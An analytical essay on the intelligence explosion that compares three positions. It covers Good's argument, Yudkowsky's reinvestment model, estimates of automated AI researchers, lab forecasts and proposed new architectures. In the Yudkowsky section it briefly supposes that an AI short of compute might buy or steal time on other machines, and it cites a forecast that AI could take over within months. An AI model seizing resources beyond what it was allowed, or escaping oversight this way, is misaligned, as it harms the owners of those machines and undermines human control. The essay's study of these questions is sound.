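# Three positions on the intelligence explosion: feasible and near, feasible but not with current models, and externally limited

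## What an intelligence explosion is and how the three positions differ

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical sharp acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), caused by AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the term in 1965. The leading AI companies are now trying to automate their own research, so what would follow has become a practical question. One position holds that an intelligence explosion is feasible and near. Another holds that it is feasible, but not with today's kind of model. A third holds that the world outside the AI system limits what any model could do, however intelligent it became.

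### The loop

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a mechanism with two steps. First, AI systems add research labour by writing code, running experiments and analysing results, and a developer can run as many copies as its chips allow. Second, that labour produces better AI. A better system may need less compute to run, so the same chips support more copies, or it may be more capable, so each copy does better research. Either way, effective research labour grows and the cycle repeats.

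Leading companies employ thousands of researchers, but Chan and colleagues estimate that a single company's chips could already support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI systems cost about as much to run as today's systems do.

Loops of this kind are common in technology. Better chips run better chip-design software, which helps engineers design better chips. Chan and colleagues argue that AI may differ in how much of the work the product itself does. As AI systems replace people on a growing share of research tasks, each improvement speeds up a larger share of the next round.

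The loop can also include hardware. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes between an explosion in which AI improves only software, one in which it also improves chip technology, and a "full-stack" one in which it improves chip production as well. Much of the current debate concerns software alone, because developers can use an improved program almost at once, whereas new chip factories take years to build. A software intelligence explosion would run on a roughly fixed stock of chips.

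Many people call the loop recursive self-improvement, but they define the term in conflicting ways. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that some writers apply it to any feedback from AI to AI development, some only to feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, and some only to a loop that runs by itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the strictest definition, an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. But Cunningham (2026) notes in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Jack Clark, a co-author of that piece, has elsewhere allowed for a "prosaic" version, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI companies. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, includes even cases where people do nearly all the work and the gains soon fade. His broad definition is the most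 useful for comparing the three positions because it leaves open whether the loop accelerates, which is where they differ.

### Pace, or the absence of people

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less, in contrast to the "rapid but largely steady progress" of recent years. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) gave a different definition to the 25 researchers they interviewed in August and September 2025. In their definition, AI develops more advanced AI, which develops still more advanced AI, "faster and better than the last time", and capabilities grow exponentially. Past a certain point, the process sustains itself and "no longer requires human intervention".

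Suppose a few hundred people at a company still choose the research directions and approve the results, while AI does everything in between, and the company makes three years' worth of progress in four months. This is an intelligence explosion by Chan and colleagues' pace definition, but the company hasn't reached the decisive point in the interview definition because people are still involved. Now suppose AI does all of a company's research, but its models improve at the same pace as in 2025. The company has reached that decisive point, but this isn't an intelligence explosion by the pace definition because progress hasn't sped up.

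The interview definition is ambiguous about whether this company without researchers counts. "Faster … than the last time" seems to exclude it, while the reference to exponential growth includes it. A quantity that doubles every year grows exponentially, but an explosion defined by pace requires each doubling to take less time than the one before. Anthropic points out that the length of the software tasks models can complete has been doubling for years, so if exponential growth were enough, the explosion would already have been under way for years.

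The pace definition allows people to stay involved, as long as they are not the cause of the acceleration. Chan and colleagues note that a software-driven explosion requires self-sustaining acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses this term for cases where AI systems are enough to speed up progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training chips. A company can keep its researchers and still meet that condition, but not if it must keep hiring more of them to sustain the speed-up.

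Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for something far more extreme, AI capability that reaches infinity in finite time. Some equations behave this way, but Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects the real process to do so, since some limit would stop it first. An economist could therefore show that no explosion will occur in this sense without settling whether ten years of progress might happen in one.

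Chan and colleagues concede that nobody has worked out how to make the pace definition precise. It would have to specify how many years of progress are compressed into how many months, and how progress is measured. It is still the better definition for comparing the three positions, because it leaves open what part people will play.

### What an intelligence explosion is not

Automating AI research means having AI systems do some or all of the work of researchers and engineers. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, grade such automation by who checks the improvements. A person may review every change, an automatic test may score the changes while people audit the outcome, or the system may check and apply its own changes with no human review. In nearly all of the 1,250 papers they surveyed, a human auditor remains. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably"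 follow once machines could design better machines, but the models of Cunningham and colleagues show that even a fully automated laboratory could make slower and slower progress if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough.

Fast progress can also be misleading. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. It compares how much an improvement adds to research productivity with how quickly further improvements become harder. The effects of an improvement grow from one generation of systems to the next if the number is above one, and die away if it is below one. In Burtsev's basic model, extra money, chips or staff speed up progress without changing this number. Test scores can therefore rise steeply whether the number is above or below one, and the field could cross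 that threshold some time before anyone noticed an acceleration.

An intelligence explosion differs from the arrival of human-level AI because its threshold isn't a particular level of ability. IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* ties the two together, claiming that without AI able to compete with the best human minds there would be only "growth as usual", because the speed of human thought would still set the pace. This is a good argument as long as people remain the slowest step in AI research, but it gives less reason to think an explosion must wait until AI matches people at everything, since a system might become superb at AI research while remaining clumsy with physical objects. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* similarly argues that the label "artificial general intelligence" matters less than whether a system can reliably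 redesign and upgrade itself.

Superintelligence is a level of intelligence far above the human one. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Cunningham quotes, defined it as at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Fifty years of steady work might produce it without an intelligence explosion, and an explosion might also end before reaching that level.

### What current models are

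The models at issue are large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Claude. Each is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of adjustable numbers called weights. All the leading models use a design known as the Transformer, and the positions differ on whether AI research needs a successor to it.

Training sets the weights in stages. First, the developer has the network repeatedly predict the next fragment of text across more writing than anyone could read in a lifetime, much of it from the internet. The developer then trains it on human experts' demonstrations of good answers. The third stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts at a problem, a check determines whether each attempt succeeded, and training adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely.

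This last stage has driven much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding, where answers can be checked quickly and reliably, for example by running a program's tests. Chan and colleagues regard it as an open question how widely the method generalises. AI research itself looks fairly well suited to it, since an AI agent can change a piece of training code and soon see whether the change helped. In biology, the check may be a laboratory experiment that takes longer, costs more and gives noisier results.

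To do research, a model has to do more than answer once and stop. Developers therefore surround it with software that Chen and colleagues call a harness, which includes instructions, tools, memory stores and rules for when to stop. Inside a harness, the model becomes an agent that looks at the state of a task, acts, looks at the result and continues. In ordinary use its weights stay fixed, so what it learns during a task is lost unless the harness saves it in notes or files. Some researchers are working on systems that update their weights during use.

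All of this takes chips, which are needed to train new models, run experiments to test ideas, and run finished models, including the ones that do research. A large training run can take three months or more. Even a very capable research agent would have to wait for it to finish, unless the agent found a way to shorten training or to improve the existing model without training a new one from scratch.

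### Three questions

The three positions differ in their answers to three questions.

One question is whether today's kind of model can take over AI research, which involves choosing which problems deserve attention and recognising dead ends as well as writing code and running experiments that someone else has specified. Anthropic has commercial reasons to be confident, but calls it "genuinely unclear" whether present training methods and architectures can produce that judgement. People who think the explosion is near expect an answer within a few years. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, gave a probability of more than 60% that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). His forecast is about automation and doesn't cover whether progress would then accelerate.

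Better AI adds research labour, but each improvement is usually harder to find than the last. Automated research would accelerate itself only if the labour grew fast enough to make up for the rising difficulty. Otherwise progress would slow, even if AI did all the research.

*Does the outside world cap the result?* Chips, data, slow experiments and human institutions might all hold back progress in ways that more thinking alone cannot fix. Hardly anyone denies that a cap exists. Even Chan and colleagues, who urge governments to prepare for an explosion, expect AI progress to meet computational and physical limits eventually. The dispute is about how high the cap is. If it is far above present systems, years of progress could still happen in months before AI reached it.

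| Position | Can current models take over AI research? | Would automated research accelerate itself? | Does the outside world cap the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible and near | Yes, within a few years | Yes | Only after a very large gain |
| Feasible, but not with current models | No, a different kind of system has to come first | Yes, once such a system exists | Only after a very large gain |
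| Limited from outside | Perhaps | Briefly at most | Yes, early enough to prevent or blunt an explosion |

The "perhaps" in the bottom row matters because one person can believe both that current models cannot do the research and that the environment limits progress. The first claim is about a type of machine, and the second is about the world any machine would have to work in. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* makes both claims. It forecasts that language models will flatten out well short of superhuman ability, and it observes that no recursive process in the planet's history has ever escaped every limit. It expects rapid progress to resume once developers add capabilities such as memory and iterative exploration, but only "for a while". The essay predates today's agents, which have some of both capabilities, so its forecast about language models needs checking against newer evidence,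 though its two claims remain consistent with each other.

Someone could also reject the explosion on the middle question alone. They might expect current models to take over AI research and see no shortage of chips or data, but still think that good ideas will run out faster than the new labour can find them. Field and colleagues mention this argument from diminishing returns together with "fundamental constraints" when they describe critics such as the AI researcher François Chollet. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) responds to his essay against the idea. The two objections should be kept separate because evidence that ideas are getting harder to find doesn't show that chips are running short.

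A forecaster looking only a few years ahead can find it hard to distinguish the effects of using the wrong kind of model from those of a chip shortage. Anthropic includes both in a single scenario, which it considers unlikely, where the present trend stalls because models lack a judgement that more data and chips will not provide, or because the supply of chips and energy cannot keep up. The remedies are very different, since a single research group could find a new architecture through one good idea, while ending an electricity shortage requires building power stations.

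## The first position: feasible and near

People who expect an intelligence explosion soon rely on two claims. The first is that if AI systems become good enough at AI research, the improvements they make will take AI far past the human level. The second is that AI systems will reach that point within a few years. I. J. Good argued for the first claim about sixty years ago, while most of the evidence on timing dates from 2026.

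### Good's argument

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. His argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) starts from that definition:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore design machines better than any person can.
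3. It could therefore design a machine even better than itself.
4. That machine could design a better one again, and so on, until machines had left human intelligence far behind.

The first step is hard to dispute, and the second follows from the definition. The third is less certain. If people designed the ultraintelligent machine, something that designs better than people should be able to improve on their work. But Good compared his machine with any single person, and whole companies build today's AI systems. A machine could outperform each engineer at a company and still be worse at design than all of them working together. Running many copies of the machine would close much of this gap.

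The fourth step is incomplete, because every machine could design a better one and the total gain could still be limited. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that scores ten points higher on some test, the next gain is five points, the one after that is two and a half, and the gains keep halving. The total gain then never exceeds twenty points. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report for the research institute MIRI, Yudkowsky (2013) quotes a principle that would rule this out, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis: within a certain class of systems, any increase in a designer's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. The gains would then stop shrinking, but progress would accelerate only if each round also took less time than the last.

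Good was wrong about the date. Boys Who Cried AI, a website that records failed AI forecasts, quotes him as writing that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. He also believed that its designers would first need to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both. None of the four steps depends on a date, so the missed date doesn't undermine them, but anyone who thinks the explosion is near needs separate evidence about timing.

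### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky recast Good's argument as a question about investment. An AI system or its developers can use the system's cognitive labour to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, all of which let the system do more of it. The question is how much additional labour each unit of invested labour yields.

He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi started up in Chicago in 1942. Neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. If k is below one, the reaction dies away, and if it is above one, the reaction grows exponentially. Burtsev's reproduction number for AI research works in much the same way.

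The speed also depends on how long each generation takes. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because it needed the 0.6% of neutrons that atoms release late. If the prompt neutrons, which atoms release almost immediately, had produced the same k on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Better AI software resembles a prompt neutron, and a new chip factory resembles a delayed one. Yudkowsky uses the reactor only as a simple process to start from, not as an argument by analogy.

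He then described three possible levels of return. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below one because each further gain of the same size in performance takes exponentially more effort. If a million units of effort bring a gain of six, ten million bring only seven. An AI that put its gain of six back into research would have 1,000,006 units and would gain almost nothing further.

In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above one. The world economy has behaved this way for decades, growing roughly exponentially as people reinvest what they discover, and AI systems would join it gradually. Growth would still be very fast by ordinary standards. Yudkowsky cites the economist Robin Hanson's prediction that the world economy would take between a month and a year to double.

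In an intelligence explosion, k is well above one and the AI can reinvest quickly, for example by rewriting its own software. Yudkowsky had two main reasons to expect this. The first was that human evolution didn't need exponentially more natural selection for each step up in intelligence. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the one from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He also pointed out that farming, science and computers all built on one another while human brains stayed the same. Nobody could use science to enlarge a scientist's brain or speed up its neurons, but an AI could improve the system that does its thinking.

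The second reason is better because it explains why past economic growth isn't a ceiling on what AI could do, although it gives no value for k. The evolutionary comparison is much weaker because the time evolution took to get from one species to another is a poor guide to how much work an engineer would need. Yudkowsky admits that the comparison is "incredibly oversimplified". He left the size of the returns as an open problem, and researchers have since tried to estimate it from the history of AI software.

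Yudkowsky also expected an AI to work around obstacles. Uranium bricks can't counteract a rod that absorbs their neutrons, but an AI that ran short of computing power might make its software more efficient, or buy or steal time on other machines. This is a large part of why people who hold this position tend to see bottlenecks as delays.

### The argument today

The current argument starts by requiring only that AI systems become good at AI research, whereas Good's required a machine that could surpass every person at every intellectual activity.

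Chan and colleagues give several reasons to think this work may be automated before most other work. It happens mainly on computers, so an AI system doesn't need to handle physical equipment. Much of it has clear measures of success. The first company to automate it would gain a large advantage over its competitors. AI companies also have better data on their own working methods than on anyone else's.

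Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains why a company could run so many copies of an AI researcher. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has just trained a leading model can use the same chips to run many copies. Forethought estimated that there would probably be hundreds of thousands, each producing about ten words a second, and expected the number to rise to many millions within a few years. Human researchers, by contrast, take decades to educate and cannot be copied.

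The workforce would also keep growing, because improvements in software would be applied to it immediately. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI did all the research, even today's rate of efficiency improvement would multiply the automated workforce by a hundred within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow by that much.

To judge whether so many extra researchers would make a difference, Chan and colleagues suggest imagining the reverse. If the leading companies had a tenth as many researchers, or if their researchers worked ten times more slowly, AI progress would probably slow dramatically. This is a reasonable argument that research labour matters today, but it is less informative about what happens when a company goes from thousands of researchers to millions, because researchers may duplicate each other's work or have to wait for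 each other's results.

### Twenty million researchers

Chan and colleagues get their figure of "at least millions" of researchers by dividing the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that models could produce in a day by the number that make up a day of a researcher's work. They estimate that OpenAI alone has enough chips to run models that produce about ten trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, about a working day. Dividing ten trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers.

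They allow for the second number to be ten times too high or too low, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The last row of the table goes beyond that range.

| Tokens needed for one researcher-day | Researchers supported by ten trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 200 million |
| 500,000 (central estimate) | 20 million |
| 5 million | 2 million |
| 500 million (a thousand times the central estimate) | 20,000 |

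The argument depends on the assumption that expert-level systems will need no more compute to run than today's. The 500,000 tokens are what existing models wrote during a long task, regardless of the quality of the result. A system might need to generate far more tokens to match experts.

Forethought takes seriously the possibility that the first systems to automate AI research might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. This is plausible because models already tend to do better when developers let them use more computing power on a problem.

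The calculation also assumes that OpenAI devotes all its capacity for running models to research, leaving none for customers. If expert-level work takes a thousand times more compute than the central estimate and the company reserves a tenth of its capacity for research, the AI workforce falls from 20 million to 2,000, no larger than the human one.

That workforce could still grow quickly as costs fall. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has dropped between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. At those rates, a thousandfold cost disadvantage would disappear in about one to three years. But part of the drop came from better hardware, so software improvements alone would take longer. The running-cost assumption therefore affects when a company could have millions of automated researchers more than whether it ever could.

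The number of researchers doesn't measure how much they discover. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. They use this point to argue that more capable models could be worth more than their number implies, but it also means that 20 million copies of a mediocre model could be worth much less.

### How near the laboratories think it is

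Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that an AI able to build its own successor isn't inevitable but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". It thought the evidence pointed towards a milder outcome, in which AI does most of the development work while people still choose directions and judge results. It expected that in 2026 models would manage tasks that take a skilled person days, and in 2027 tasks that take weeks.

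Clark, whose forecast for the end of 2028 is bolder than this, also co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and others. They write that AI systems are on track to automate most, and possibly all, AI research and development within a few years. They mention a tentative extrapolation in which AI can complete months-long research projects by mid-2028.

The extrapolation uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Anthropic reports that METR measured a horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours, which is five doublings from 16 hours. Chan and colleagues report that horizons have recently doubled about every three months, and every seven months before that.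 Counting from spring 2026, five doublings would end in summer 2027 at the faster rate and in early 2029 at the slower one. METR described 16 hours as close to the most its tasks could measure, so the forecast extends the trend into a range where nobody had good measurements.

More recent statements suggest that company leaders believe the loop has begun. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, and that the delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Two weeks would do little to slow a loop in which each round took a year, so Amodei seems to be preparing for much shorter rounds.

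The essay *2027*, published in The Random Archivist, quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI is recursive self-improvement). Later that month, Google chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors that he expected RSI to speed up the company's AI work further over the next twelve months. The essay also reports that OpenAI gave one of its models a "High" rating for AI self-improvement in November. These reports deserve less weight than the companies' own publications because they come from a personal newsletter.

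All these companies benefit when investors believe that AI models will soon build better ones, because they sell such models and need enormous sums for chips. Statements on an earnings call are especially hard to separate from that interest. Amodei's waiting period is slightly better evidence of sincere belief because it delays Anthropic, though by only two weeks.

People outside the companies have moved in the same direction, which strengthens the case. In autumn 2026 METR published an investigation of Anthropic based on 11 weeks of access to internal data. Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), mostly because of its own AI. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had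 expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz thinks a "naive extrapolation" puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

Others revised their forecasts too. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. But these people are reacting to the same report, so their forecasts aren't entirely independent. Anthropic supplied the report's data and redacted most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate of how much AI had contributed, along with the analysis of possible bottlenecks. A doubled pace is also much slower than years of progress in months, and one doubling is weak evidence for predicting the next.

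### One scale of intelligence

Good's definition treats intelligence as something a machine can have more of than any person, across every kind of mental work. Chalmers's thesis requires intelligence to be measurable on a scale, because otherwise two increases could not be equal. On this view, intelligence is a general capacity inside the system. Better algorithms or more computing power increase it, and the increase carries over from one task to another. Anthropic relies on this assumption when it expects AI systems that can automate AI research to have skills that "would transfer to the rest of science".

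Chilson and Schwitzgebel, two philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, reject the idea of a single scale of intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), they define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a vast number of possible goals and environments, and a system can be excellent with some and hopeless with others. To give it one overall score, someone would have to list the kinds of task, decide how much each one counts and combine the results. Equally reasonable methods might give very different scores, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel think none of them is the correct one.

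They apply this to the intelligence explosion. A graph of exponential growth in intelligence plots intelligence against time. If systems have no single order from less to more intelligent, there is nothing to plot, and "it can't be intelligence that grows exponentially".

They also expect AI to be "strange intelligence", combining superhuman abilities with surprising failures in ways that people rarely do. For example, language models can score above the human average on IQ tests but lack a person's ability to cope with a wide range of real situations. Even if test scores and other abilities go together in people, they may not in machines.

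This is a strong objection to Chalmers's thesis as he worded it, because "an equal increase in intelligence" has no clear meaning if the size of the increase depends on an arbitrary choice of weights. The objection is weaker against the simpler claim that each AI system could be more intelligent than the last. If a new model is better than its predecessor at every task, it is more intelligent under any choice of weights. Good's four steps don't require measuring how many times more intelligent it is.

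Anthropic writes that every capability it can measure has so far followed the same upward curve, including less tangible ones such as code quality. But most of the measurements it describes concern software and AI research, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against judging a system's wider abilities from tests in one area. They also warn sceptics that a model that makes an absurd mistake no human would make may still be extremely capable, just as people who fall for optical illusions are.

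### Whether skill at AI research is enough

An advocate could argue for an explosion without appealing to general intelligence. Forethought's argument concerns systems that can replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company, and such a system could be useless at law or carpentry. Part of the progress in these systems can also be measured on a natural scale, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If better software halves that amount, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. In this version, the research workforce grows explosively, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection doesn't apply to that quantity.

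The same difficulty arises when models become more capable as well as cheaper. Chan and colleagues' model of the feedback loop uses a single number for software quality, and they concede that it is unclear how this number should weigh new abilities against lower costs. They assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to gains in capability, which they call potentially questionable. This assumption raises a small version of the problem Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe, because someone has to decide how many ordinary researchers a better one is worth.

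An argument that requires AI to be skilled only at AI research also supports a weaker conclusion. An explosion in that skill would produce extraordinary automated AI researchers, but they would surpass human intelligence in every field only if their skills carried over or they built other systems with the missing skills. Human researchers already build AI for biology and medicine, so automated ones could presumably do the same. But they would need data and feedback from those fields, and they couldn't get all of it by experimenting on their own code.

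AI research requires many skills, and a strange intelligence might be excellent at most of them but weak at one. Anthropic discusses this using Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit how much faster the whole can go. If AI did 95% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 5% at their old speed, research would go 20 times faster. That would still be an explosion by the pace definition, since a year's progress would take less than three weeks.

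In response to the worry about missing skills, Anthropic grants that its models may never become good at choosing which problems matter. But it argues that paradigm-changing ideas such as the Transformer arrive years apart, while most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If AI does that work, people can spend most of their time setting direction, which Anthropic estimates is a single-digit percentage of the total work, and each person can steer far more research than before.

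This is plausible for a moderate speed-up, but at 20 times the present pace, the same people would have to choose among and interpret 20 times as many experiments, so their share of the work might not stay at 5%. Anthropic already has this problem on a smaller scale. Human code review has become a bottleneck there, and its staff now produce far more ideas with AI than the company can pursue.

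## The second position: feasible, but not with current models

Anthropic expects weak judgement about research ideas to slow the loop. People who hold the second position think that this and several other weaknesses would stop current models from running the loop at all, and that a different kind of system could do better. They disagree about what that system would be. Three prominent advocates of a replacement are former Meta chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. All three doubt that language models are enough, but Byrnes is the one who argues at length that building the replacement would lead to an explosion.

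### What current models lack

Florida requires learner drivers to complete 50 hours of supervised driving. Waymo's driving software has covered more than 200 million miles on roads and billions more in simulation, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article about attempts to replace language models. The contrast illustrates a difference in sample efficiency, which is how little experience a system needs to learn something new. The comparison is a little unfair, since a teenager has already spent years learning how objects and people move, but the gap is still enormous.

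Low sample efficiency would hurt the loop most where experience is slow and expensive to gain. An AI agent can run a small training experiment thousands of times and learn from the results, but it can't do that with a full-scale training run that takes three months. An engineer may have a good sense of what goes wrong at that scale after ten such runs. If an AI system needed ten thousand, it would never develop the same sense, and people would have to keep making the most expensive decisions.

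Current models also stop learning when training ends, so an agent that spends a month finding out why a training method fails can pass on only its notes. Chen and colleagues mention "scientific amnesia", in which automated research systems get better results from one project to the next without building up any knowledge of how to do research. The loop can't speed up without that knowledge. But developers can train the next model on records of the last one's work, so this gap alone would probably delay the loop until each new release rather than stop it.

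A world model is an internal representation of how things work, which a system can use to predict the results of an action. Evidence on whether language models have them is mixed. In 2022, researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules, and found that its internal activity represented the board. In a later study, a model learned to give almost perfect driving directions in New York, but its internal map was full of impossible routes. An agent with a world model with similar flaws could do well on familiar tasks but fail when something unexpected happened during a project.

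Models of the physical world matter less for a software explosion than for one that includes chips and factories. But advocates of world models want them to cover abstract causes and effects too, such as which steps would lead to a successful product launch. They suspect that language models are often unreliable on long tasks because they lack this kind of world model.

Judgement about research ideas is the hardest of these abilities to train. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, but no program can check in advance whether a question is worth asking. Chen and colleagues split the task of setting research directions into verifying results and choosing what is worth evaluating. Better tests help only with verification. If a company had millions of automated researchers that chose experiments poorly, it would use up its computing power and learn very little.

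### Intelligence as the ability to learn

Good defined his machine by how well it performs. The second position relies on a different definition of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a stated range of tasks, taking into account its built-in knowledge, its past experience, and how different the new tasks are from anything it has met.

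Suppose two programs play chess equally well, one after a hundred games and the other after a hundred million. If they started with the same built-in knowledge, the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition. He treats skill as merely the output of intelligence, because a developer can give a system almost any amount of skill with enough data or built-in rules. A system made that way may be excellent at the tasks it was built for but hopeless at new ones.

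Chollet's distinction explains how someone can be impressed by current models and still doubt that they could run the loop. Research is supposed to produce something new, so practice can't cover all of it in advance. But if Anthropic is right that most progress doesn't depend on paradigm-changing ideas, stored skill could still produce much of it. A company could also make up for inefficient learning by running a huge number of cheap experiments. The distinction therefore weakens the first position most if progress depends on ideas unlike any in the training data.

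Chollet didn't claim that his definition of intelligence was the only correct one. He built a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI to measure intelligence as he defined it, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may measure aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence. This is a good reason to be cautious about the scores, but a weaker objection to the definition, which someone could also apply to learning chemistry or a new programming language.

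### Three proposed replacements

LeCun's position has not softened as language models have improved. In July 2026 he explained why he considers them a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). On 16 September he told an audience in Paris that they were not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, 2026, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*). Two weeks later he said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He therefore advocates the "not with current models" half of the position, but his statements give little support to the claim that an intelligence explosion will follow.

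LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. A language model predicts the next fragment of text, and a video model may predict every pixel. JEPA compresses what it observes into an abstract summary that leaves out unimportant details, then predicts how the summary will change. A second system would act, observe the consequences and learn from them. A robot using V-JEPA 2, Meta's version, followed commands to move objects it had never seen. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to develop world models that predict the effects of actions.

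Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người* reports a calculation that LeCun often uses to support his view. A typical language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens of three bytes each, or 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the child's eyes send the brain two megabytes a second, which adds up to roughly 100 terabytes. So a small child has taken in more data than a model trained on much of the internet.

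The calculation is a reasonable argument that text leaves out a lot, but a weak one about sample efficiency, because by this count the child needed more data than the model did. Much of what a child sees is also repetitive. LeCun's conclusion is about human-like intelligence, which automated AI research may not require.

Marcus expects the first human-level AI to combine insights from deep learning with something else, according to *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. He favours adding symbolic reasoning, in which a program manipulates explicit concepts and rules, to neural networks. Symbolic AI dominated the field in the 1970s, when researchers turned doctors' advice on bacterial infections into a program of hundreds of if-then rules. The program was easy to understand, but it left out anything the doctors couldn't put into words. A "neurosymbolic" system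 would use a neural network for that kind of intuition and symbols for exact reasoning.

Yuan Cao, who left Google DeepMind to found the neurosymbolic company Unreasonable Labs, thinks language models alone cannot produce truly new ideas. He compares a language model to a net that still has small holes however tightly it is woven. His company says its system designed a strong, flexible and light sheet by borrowing the layered structure of a butterfly's wing. But when journalists at Transformer gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it produced a similar design that looked passable to them. Scientists had also been publishing on such structures for decades. The case doesn't show that either system can invent, and Cao's claim is hard to test because it is hard to establish that an idea was missing from a model's training data.

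Byrnes expects a much sharper break from current models. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that the human brain has and language models lack. His evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he regards as a single learning algorithm repeated about a hundred million times. The instructions for building it fit in the genome, and that one design has been enough for people to invent farming, computers and rockets. Nobody yet knows how it works. He therefore expects a "brain-like" system that teaches itself what it needs to know, as a person does in an unfamiliar job.

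The brain is good evidence that such an algorithm can exist. Byrnes's other claim, that language models will never match it, has much less support. He says that he won't argue for it in the essay and that he could be wrong. His usual test is whether an AI could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. This is much harder than automating AI research, and a model might automate that research before it could pass the test.

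### Learning from one's own output

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) shows mathematically why models have no tendency to improve when each is trained on text written by the previous one. This kind of training might seem promising because a model can write far more text than people can.

Call the probabilities that the old model gives to every possible text Q, and those of its successor R. If developers train the successor only to predict the old model's text, its average error is

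H(Q) + D(Q‖R).

H(Q) is the unpredictability of the old model's writing, which the successor cannot change. D(Q‖R) measures how far the successor's probabilities are from the old model's, and it falls to zero only when they are identical. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy of the old model, and more computing power only brings the successor closer to being one.

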